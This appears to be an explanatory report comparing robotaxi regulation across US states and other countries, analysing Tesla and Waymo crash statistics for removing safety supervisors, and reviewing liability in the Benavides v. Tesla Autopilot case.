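The federal order still requires less of Level 2 companies. If a driverless Waymo car and a Tesla charter car each scraped a parked van in San Francisco and did $2,000 of damage, Waymo would have to report the crash and Tesla wouldn't, under the version in force since June 2025. For Level 2 cars, the order covers only crashes in which somebody died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. It also doesn't require a running total of miles, so even a complete list of Tesla's crashes would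 not give a crash rate. Extending California's mileage and braking reports to Level 2 taxi services would be a fairly simple improvement, since the companies' cars already record most of the data.

### Texas, Arizona and Nevada

A 2017 Texas law allows cars to operate with no human driver and bars cities from making their own rules for them. Since May 2026, Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has also required companies to get state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. A company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data, reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and meet federal standards or hold an exemption. It also needs insurance and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicles.

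The state requires no minimum mileage and no stage with a safety driver. A company may therefore put a monitor in the passenger seat, a driver at the wheel, or no one in the car, and Tesla could switch between these whenever it chose. The state can suspend or restrict an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

Arizona has a similar system, which it set up by governor's order in 2018 and turned into law in 2021. A company that wants to run cars without a driver gives the state a written statement, with much the same assurances as in Texas, and a plan for dealing with the police. The governor suspended Uber's testing in Arizona days after the Tempe crash.

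Nevada's rules fall in between. A company needs a testing certificate from the state's motor vehicle department and, as in California, $5 million of cover. A person must be at the controls during testing unless the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Charging for rides requires a separate permit from the state's transport regulator.

The objection to the Texan and Arizonan approach is that nobody outside the company examines its evidence before the cars are on the road. Supporters can reply that outside review does not catch everything, since Waymo's cars drove into construction zones even after the company had passed through California's permit stages. That episode supports having the power to intervene quickly after a problem appears, which Texas now has too. But prior review has the separate benefit of making a company wait if it isn't ready or would prefer not to show its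 evidence.

### What the federal government decides

States decide who may drive and on what terms, while the federal government sets standards for the vehicle. A company that tests software in an ordinary car needs no federal permit, because the car already meets those standards. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. The usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and to get it the company must show, for instance, that its design is as safe as one that meets the standard. NHTSA granted one to Nuro for its small delivery vehicle in 2020. Since 2025 it has also offered a quicker exemption for American-built vehicles used in research and demonstrations, and Zoox received the first. California asks for a copy of any exemption before it allows driverless testing (§227.42(f)(5)).

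Tesla claims that some of the standards don't apply to the Cybercab. If that is right, the company would avoid the limit of 2,500, so NHTSA's inquiry into the claim matters for the size of the fleet as well as for its equipment.

Congress has considered raising the limit. The House passed a bill to do so in 2017, but its Senate counterpart stalled. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new version, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would allow each manufacturer up to 90,000 exempt vehicles a year and require companies to have a safety case. It would also restrict states' power to set their own standards for automated vehicles.

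That last point could matter a good deal to California. Covington suggests that federal law may already override the state's requirements for a two-way voice link and a cabin indicator, because these govern the vehicle's design. A broader federal law could also put the state's safety-case review in doubt. Companies would then have one set of rules nationwide, but states would be less able to notice and correct problems that federal regulators had missed.

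### Britain, Germany, the European Union and China

Under a voluntary code of practice, Britain lets companies test without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator is ready to take control. That person may be outside the vehicle, which California's first stage does not allow.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a fuller system, which the government plans to bring into force in the second half of 2027. To be authorized, a vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who doesn't drive but must be able to take over on request. Others will have none, and a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing them. In 2025 ministers decided that permits for pilot taxi and bus services without a safety driver would start earlier than planned, in spring 2026, ahead of the rest of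 the Act.

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021 and requires each to have a "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, much like a remote assistant. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. During testing, though, the supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle all the time. So although the job title is the same, the law expects the supervisor to catch the software's errors only during testing.

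European regulators treat Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a driver-assistance system, so the customer remains the driver. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation lets a national authority approve technology that existing rules don't cover, if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and applies only in that country until others accept it or the EU as a whole approves it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system under Article 39 in 2026. American regulators don't make this check before sale and rely on investigations and recalls afterwards.

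China requires supervisors in early tests and lets cities relax the requirement in stages. Its transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines allow a fully autonomous taxi to have a remote safety officer instead of one on board, if the city agrees and each officer covers no more than three cars. Waymo's remote agents cover about 43 cars each. A ratio of one to three may allow almost continuous watching, though it costs much more.

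China has also become stricter about driver-assistance systems. After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car that had been using one, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise these systems as "autonomous driving" and tightened control of software updates. It then drafted a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 systems. California's DMV, by comparison, does not require a Level 2 taxi service to pass a test before it opens.

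| Place | Must a person be in the car at first? | Main conditions for going without one | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, in the driver's seat | 50,000 supervised miles, safety case, state permit; no fares until deployment | New rules, April 2026; Waymo's driverless cars barred from freeways, November 2026 |
| Texas | No | Company certifies its vehicles; state authorization for commercial use | Authorization required since May 2026 |
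| Arizona | No | Written statement and a plan for the police | 2021 law |
| Nevada | Only if the car cannot make itself safe | Testing certificate, $5 million of cover; separate permit for fares | Up to 5,000 Tesla and 1,000 Waymo cars approved with conditions, August 2026 |
| US federal government | No rule | Vehicle standards or an exemption; crash reports | House subcommittee approved a bill, February 2026 |
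| Britain | A driver or operator, who may be remote | Authorization under the 2024 Act; early permits for pilot services | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Yes, a supervisor on the spot during testing | Vehicle approval, approved area, remote technical supervisor | Law in force since 2021 |
| European Union (Tesla's supervised system) | Yes, the customer, always | Does not apply | Dutch approval, 2026 |
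| China | Yes | City's consent; one remote officer for at most three taxis | Compulsory standard for Level 2 systems drafted in 2025 |

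## Deciding when the supervisor can be removed

A company can reasonably remove the supervisor once its software alone drives at least as safely as an ordinary person. A permit is poor evidence of this, because Texas requires no supervised miles and the 50,000 that California requires are too few to reveal a rare fault.

A good safety record with supervisors isn't enough to justify removing them either, because it depends on the supervisors as well as on *e*, the software's rate of dangerous errors. The company can estimate *e* by working out what would have happened if its supervisors had not stepped in, or by running a few cars without supervisors and counting the crashes.

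### What a record without crashes proves

Imagine a fleet that drives *n* miles without a crash. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is exp(−*r* × *n*). That chance drops to 5 percent when *r* × *n* is about 3. A fleet with a crash rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate. They call this shortcut the *rule of three*. (The 300 staged hazards suggested earlier for testing supervisors come from the same rule.)

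On 22 July 2026 Tesla's AI chief told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Fox Business reported. That record can't rule out a rate as high as one notable incident per 127,000 miles (three divided by 380,000). Human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000, according to Smart Cities Dive. Templeton's rough figure of one per 500,000 covers the whole country, and city streets presumably produce more crashes per mile. A fleet as safe as the drivers in those four cities would have about a 20% chance of driving 380,000 miles without such a crash, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about a 5% chance.

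The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable. Two days before the call, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described four new crash reports from Tesla. In one, a car turning into a Dallas parking lot drove into a metal chain across the entrance. The crashes were minor, and Tesla may reasonably have left them out, but then the upper bound applies only to incidents that Tesla considers notable.

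For deaths, the rule gives a much longer distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

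One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before release by test driving alone.

Less serious crashes are far more common, so a company can learn about them much sooner. At the national rate RAND used, about 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers on that measure. But a company can infer a low death rate from a low rate of minor crashes only if its software has roughly the same mix of minor and serious crashes as people do. It may not, since a car that parks well could still fail to detect a person in a yellow raincoat.

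### Tesla's crashes with and without a monitor

Tesla's crash reports are public, but the federal order doesn't collect mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for mileage, so anyone calculating a crash rate needs mileage data from another source.

For the period with monitors, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes in the federal data. Electrek divided that count by an estimated 800,000 miles and got one crash every 57,000 miles, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). For the driverless cars, an investor who blogs as Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

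Counts this small vary a lot by chance. A *Poisson interval* gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number of crashes.

| Arrangement | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Miles per crash (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the car, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29.4) | 57,000 (34,000 to 105,000) |
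| Nobody in the car responsible, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12.0 (7.7 to 17.9) | 83,000 (56,000 to 130,000) |

The driverless cars had about a third fewer crashes per mile, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't mean that the monitors were useless or harmful, because Tesla also had several more months to improve the software and expanded from one city to six.

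The mileage figures are also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles through November, and that the 800,000 figure is an estimate for mid-January. According to the federal reports reproduced in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026), at least six of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If the estimate leaves out unpaid miles, the crash rate with monitors was lower than one per 57,000 miles. However, Tesla later reported another January crash that the early press counts missed.

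According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla withheld every description of these crashes as confidential business information until May 2026, and was the only company filing reports on automated driving systems to do so. Tesla began removing the monitors about four months before the public could read about the crashes that happened with monitors on board.

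The crash descriptions reflected better on Tesla than many people expected. In eight of the 17 crashes Alvarez lists, another road user hit the Tesla, often from behind while it was stopped. Remote operators caused two. In the other seven, the car was driving itself when it touched something, such as a kerb, a wooden pole, a tow truck or a dog that ran into its path.

A monitor was in the car for all 17 crashes. From the passenger seat, a monitor could do little to stop a wing mirror scraping a parked truck, or a car reversing into a pole at 1 mile per hour. Removing the monitor probably made little difference to crashes of this kind, but it may have made a large difference in more serious situations, such as the near miss in which a monitor pressed the stop button as a delivery truck reversed. Crash reports don't include collisions that a monitor prevented.

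The robotaxis' driverless crash rate seems to have halved since July, though that could be chance too. Motorhead argues that they are becoming less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage grew very quickly over the same months, and Tesla announced 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On these figures, the robotaxis had nine crashes over perhaps 450,000 miles up to the end of July, or one per 50,000 miles, and 15 over about 1.5 million miles after that, or one per 100,000.

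The severity categories also need careful reading. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September case in Dallas that the federal data class as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one rider said they had sought medical care. The software may still have made an error, since a careful driver might have slowed down for the pothole, but the crash isn't what most people imagine when they read about a robotaxi crash with a hospital visit.

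Newer claims are harder to use because the mileage is missing or unclear. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers the Cybercab's first two months, but without the mileage, eight crashes could be a good or a bad record. Tesla said on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that it was unclear whether this included supervised miles. If it does, dividing the driverless crashes by 10 million would make the cars look much safer than they are.

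### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote driver was controlling the car, three of them after 22 January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

In July 2025, a remote driver turned a stopped car across the street, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both speeds are within the 10 mile-per-hour limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. Both cars had a monitor on board who did not prevent the crash. In May, a car in Houston got stuck on a dead-end road, and the remote driver drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

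Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek noted. Remote drivers may also have rescued thousands of cars without trouble, but Tesla does not disclose how often they take over.

Five crashes are still a concern, because competitors have avoided this risk. According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote driver in control. Waymo told Senator Markey that it had one tool for moving a stuck car, which makes the car creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles, and that it had never used this tool outside training.

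These crashes are easy to miss in the federal data. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it didn't mark a remote operator in the driver-type field. Even a correct entry may not show whether that person was steering. In an older edition of the definitions, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, "Remote" covers anyone outside the car who can drive it, take over or merely assist, and only the written description shows which of these the person was doing.

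When a company takes the monitor out of a car, it loses the person who could have moved to the driver's seat and driven the car out of a dead end. Remote staff have to do that job with a worse view. Their crashes therefore belong in the driverless service's safety record, even though the software wasn't driving.

### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo has the strongest public evidence for running cars without a supervisor. The best independent study is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It examined 736 crash reports filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and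 years.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. That rate implies about 64 crashes, and the upper end of a Poisson interval for that count is only about 1.6 per million miles, so luck doesn't explain the result. Injury crashes were 81 percent less common. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, which is some evidence against the worry that cautious software brakes in ways that surprise people.

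The difference between Waymo's 736 reports and about 64 crashes matters for judging Tesla. If all 736 reports concerned driverless cars, Waymo filed one for every 68,000 miles, which is close to Tesla's figures. Press reports compared Tesla's one crash per 57,000 miles with Tesla's own estimate that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and concluded that its robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. The same method would make Waymo look more than three times as dangerous as human drivers, when it is much safer, because companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention.

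A fairer test of Tesla would apply the IIHS method to its 24 driverless crashes. Over 2 million miles, human drivers in the four IIHS cities would have had about eight police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's cars two or three. If Tesla's 24 crashes were mostly minor, like the earlier ones, its cars may well be safer than human drivers. If more than about eight were police-reportable, its cars are probably less safe.

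Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,030 for human drivers. Waymo also claims a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but its injury figure is almost the same as the one IIHS reached independently.

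The September figures cover 271 million miles, almost exactly RAND's number, but RAND's calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo was not to blame, but death rates for human drivers also include crashes involving drivers who were not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. The evidence on deaths is therefore still weaker than the evidence on injuries, even for Waymo.

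Critics have mostly questioned the comparison with human drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". The later IIHS study partly answers this question. It matches cities and years, but people may still drive at different hours and on different streets from Waymo's cars.

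Streetsblog USA (2026) called the standard set by human drivers "way too low". The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a sober professional would be harder to beat. Regulators can reasonably use the average when deciding whether to allow the cars, because the cars mostly replace average drivers. A city deciding whether to replace its bus drivers should use a higher standard.

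The results also varied between cities. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent rules on which crashes people report to the police. IIHS argues that fragmented American safety data makes accurate comparison difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

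The study ends in 2024, before the construction-zone incidents that led California to take Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways. A good average doesn't rule out a problem on one kind of road, so a company needs separate evidence for each kind before it removes the supervisor there.

### What supervisors' takeovers can reveal

Raw disengagement counts give misleading estimates of *e* for the reasons given earlier, and because a company can lower the counts by telling supervisors to wait longer before stepping in. James reports that Tesla has published no detailed safety or disengagement data for its unsupervised service.

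A company learns more from a trial if it simulates what the car would have done without each takeover. Waymo did this for the safety data it published in 2020, which covered 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Of the 47 collisions or minor contacts it counted, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened in the simulations. Counting only the real ones would have missed more than half of the total.

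The rule of three extends to this kind of evidence. Suppose supervisors take over 200 times in a million miles, there are no crashes, and simulation suggests that four of the takeovers prevented one. The best estimate of *e* is then four per million miles, and the 95 percent upper bound is about nine. That bound is more than twice the rate of police-reportable crashes among human drivers, though some of the four prevented crashes might have been too minor to report. The company learns far more from this analysis than from knowing only that there were no crashes in a million miles.

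The simulation has to include guesses about how other people would act. If a safety driver braked for a cyclist, the result depends on whether the simulated cyclist swerves. A company eager to remove its supervisors might choose optimistic assumptions without meaning to, so someone outside the company should check them. Simulating takeovers also can't reveal errors that supervisors never noticed.

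A safety case can bring this evidence together. It is most useful if the company writes down how many simulated crashes it would tolerate, and on which roads, before it sees the results. But the company usually wants to remove the supervisor, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. An outside reviewer with access to the raw records could look for the problems.

### Removing supervisors in stages

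Even good evidence leaves some uncertainty, so the first driverless stage should use only a few cars, on roads where the software has done well and at low speeds that make any crash less severe. If the software turns out to make one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, driving 50,000 miles without supervisors would lead to half a crash on average, while driving 2 million miles would lead to 20.

But small stages provide little statistical evidence that the crash rate is low. A fleet would need about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers in the four IIHS cities. Early stages can still uncover unexpected problems, such as riders who leave a door open or remote staff who can't keep up with requests.

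Tesla missed a chance to get much better evidence. Between January and August 2026, it ran cars with and without monitors in Austin in the same months, presumably with very similar software. If it had assigned monitors to cars at random and published each group's crashes and miles, outsiders could have compared the groups directly, without most of the problems with the table above. Measuring a modest difference might still have taken millions of miles, but a large one would have shown up fairly quickly.

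A staged removal should also be reversible. Waymo kept testing on California's freeways with trained specialists after the state barred its driverless cars. Tesla could put monitors back in its ordinary cars within days, but it can't put a driver in a Cybercab without fitting extra controls, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before removing the supervisor from a car like that.

### Questions for judging a removal decision

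A regulator, journalist or city official could ask a company the following questions before it removes the supervisor.

- Which incidents does the company count, and did it choose the definition before it saw the results? A phrase like "notable incidents" is not enough.
- How many miles has this software driven with nobody in the car responsible for it? If there were no crashes, dividing the miles by three gives the worst rate that the record can't exclude. The answer should leave out supervised miles.
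- Did those miles cover the same roads, speeds, weather and car model as the planned service? A major software update also weakens the older evidence.
- What would have happened if the supervisors had not taken over, and has anybody outside the company checked the simulations?
- How many errors did the supervisors miss? If nobody tested them with staged hazards, a low crash rate in the trial may owe a lot to luck.
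- Who rescues a stuck car, how often do they do it, and how often do they hit something? The answer should include every remote driver's crash.
- Who helps the riders when something other than the driving goes wrong? Yarin and Anand, who both worked on rider safety at the ride-hail company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly without a collision. An employee in the car can help a rider who falls ill or feels threatened, and a driverless service needs another way to do that.
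- What result would make the company put the supervisors back? If it can't name one, it is probably not treating the removal as a test.

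## Working out liability for a crash under human supervision

A crash under supervision usually happens because the software made a mistake and the supervisor didn't correct it in time. How much the company pays depends mostly on whether the supervisor was its customer or its employee.

### Customers and employees

If a customer was at the wheel, the injured person's lawyers start with the customer, who was legally the driver. They may not collect much. Florida, for instance, doesn't require most drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people, and a serious injury can cost far more than an ordinary driver owns. The maker can afford to pay, but the lawyers can collect from it only by proving a defective design or an inadequate warning. A customer who was hurt can also claim that the maker's advertising was misleading.

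If an employee was at the wheel, vicarious liability lets the plaintiff's lawyers hold the company liable by showing only that the employee was careless. A phone log may be enough to prove this, without expert evidence about software. The lawyers can also accuse the company of poor training or a defective design, which matters most if jurors are reluctant to blame the employee or the lawyers want punitive damages.

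A safety monitor therefore saves the company money mainly by preventing crashes, and shifts little of the civil cost of a crash away from it. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist, and a jury puts 20 percent of the fault on the monitor for pressing the stop button late and 80 percent on Tesla for the software's mistake. Tesla pays both shares. If the jury excuses the monitor because a stop button couldn't have prevented the crash, Tesla probably pays the whole amount on its own account.

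Hiring supervisors through an agency doesn't always protect a company from liability, even if it can argue that the agency is their employer. In Florida, where Tesla now runs robotaxis, a car's owner is generally liable for the negligence of anybody who drives it with the owner's permission. Similarly, if Tesla employs the driver of a Bay Area car, it still bears the cost of a crash the driver is liable for, despite its argument to California regulators that the driver remains responsible for the driving.

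### The crash on Card Sound Road

The most important case in which the supervisor was a customer is *Benavides v. Tesla*. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limits the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. According to Marquette Law School, he had been on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

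In 2025, Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, decided which claims could go to trial. According to her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away.

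McGee testified that he knew it was his job to react to a stop sign, but that he had also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Much of the trial was about whether Tesla should have designed the car for drivers who hold both beliefs.

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, said that the car lacked three features.

- **A road restriction.** Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with no barrier down the middle, and the car let McGee use Autosteer there anyway.
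- **A camera that watches the driver.** The car checked only for hands on the wheel, and McGee was looking at the floor. He was the owner with 23 lockouts in three months, and he often cleared them with a brief stop. He had already had one lockout on this trip, and one more chime would have brought another.
- **Braking for hazards outside the lane.** The emergency brakes responded to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Tahoe was parked off the road, side-on, beyond the end of McGee's lane.

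The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Before trial, Bloom dismissed two further claims, one alleging a manufacturing fault and the other that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what the car could do. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence side, says the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it. The victims were bystanders who had bought nothing from Tesla.

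### What Elon Musk's statements were for

Florida juries can use two tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. Elon Musk's statements were relevant to the second test.

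McGee said that Musk had not influenced the decision to buy the car, and nobody showed that McGee had heard his statements. Bloom still allowed the jury to hear statements about Autopilot in general, because the test concerns an ordinary buyer rather than McGee. She excluded statements that were clearly about the future. Her order lists examples of both kinds. In September 2016, Musk said that the car's radar would make it brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that this probably worked better with Autopilot on. Two days before the crash, he predicted that within about a year human intervention would make driving less safe.

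Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers kept going beyond the limits Bloom had set. This complaint has some support. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the court criticised the plaintiffs as "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context. At the end of the evidence, Bloom ruled that the jury could not use Musk's statements to decide on punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and so they had not caused the crash.

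### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was $19.47 million for the parents and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.57 million together. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Benavides v. Tesla*.

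Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share, about $86.4 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum, and Florida generally makes each party pay only its own percentage of the damages. If McGee had been a safety driver employed by Tesla, with the same split of fault, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million before any punitive damages, three times its own share.

The plaintiffs were bystanders, which also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who bears 67 percent of the fault collects nothing, and neither does the driver's family. California only reduces the award, so a driver there with $10 million in losses and 67 percent of the fault could still collect $3.3 million. Outside states like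 California, carmakers therefore face less legal risk from a crash that kills their own customer than from one that kills a pedestrian.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. On 20 February 2026 she refused, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

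The table shows what Tesla would owe under the main possible results, leaving out interest and legal costs.

| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages cut to match Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
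| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| No punitive damages, and losses cut to the $69 million Tesla proposes | $22.77 million | None | $22.77 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Even if the appeals court cut the punitive damages to match Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would still pay more than $60 million unless the court also reduced the compensation.

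### Tesla's arguments on the driver's fault

Tesla has received a good deal of outside support in the appeal. Its supporters repeat the arguments about fault that Tesla (2025) made in its motion after the verdict.

The first is that McGee, not the software, was driving. For at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, McGee had a hand on the wheel and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the car had displayed a message that it would not brake. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and said none could have avoided the crash. Its lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped at that junction, and say the plaintiffs never tried.

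This answers the claim about emergency braking well, but it is a weaker answer to the other two. Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20 percent, and both sides agreed that McGee had pressed it no further, so the car was still steering itself. In the Katy crash, the driver overrode Autopilot by flooring the pedal, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. More importantly, a road restriction or a lockout lasting several days would have taken Autopilot away from McGee long before the final 20 seconds. He would then have had to steer, which is an obvious reason not to search the floor for a phone.

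The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have searched anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But one of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter lockouts Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. Tesla calls this speculation. In a civil case, however, the plaintiffs only have to show that something is more likely than not, so "probably" is enough if the jury had good reason to believe it, and the 23 lockouts in three months were a fairly good reason.

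### Tesla's arguments on design and warnings

Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. By Tesla's count, more than 70 car models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it to certain roads. Only four watched the driver with a camera. Tesla says the Cadillac was a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also argues that a map-based restriction made little sense for a system that followed lane markings with cameras, and that it would have taken a helpful feature away from careful drivers.

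This argument is strong when applied to braking. In 2019 the industry designed emergency braking systems to react to vehicles ahead in the same lane, partly to avoid false alarms. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that if a car also reacted to objects outside its lane, it would brake more often for hazards that aren't there and might be hit from behind. The many rear-end collisions involving Uber's test cars make that a reasonable worry.

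Tesla's position on restricting the system to certain roads is harder to defend. Its software already limited the car to 45 miles per hour off highways, so it must have been able to distinguish between types of road. Tesla's manual told drivers not to use the system on roads like this one. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla didn't reply. A practice can be common across an industry and still be unreasonable, particularly if an official investigator has already advised companies against it.

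Tesla's third argument is that nobody needs a warning about an obvious danger, and that every driver knows it is dangerous to speed through a junction while looking for a phone. Tesla also says that, under Florida law, an inadequate warning can't have caused an accident if the person never read it, and McGee admitted he hadn't read the manual. According to Tesla, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the crash.

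Those alerts helped less than you might expect from their number. According to the court's order, the last one before Autopilot switched itself off came 66 seconds before impact, so most of them must have come at the very beginning of that period. The plaintiffs' case also concerned the less obvious danger that a car may steer well and still fail to stop. In a Tesla survey of 675 drivers in Germany, 47 (7 percent) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Across a whole fleet, that share would be a large number of people. Bloom accepted that McGee might have found the manual's warnings, available only on the car's touchscreen, hard to read. She also considered them closer to instructions than to warnings.

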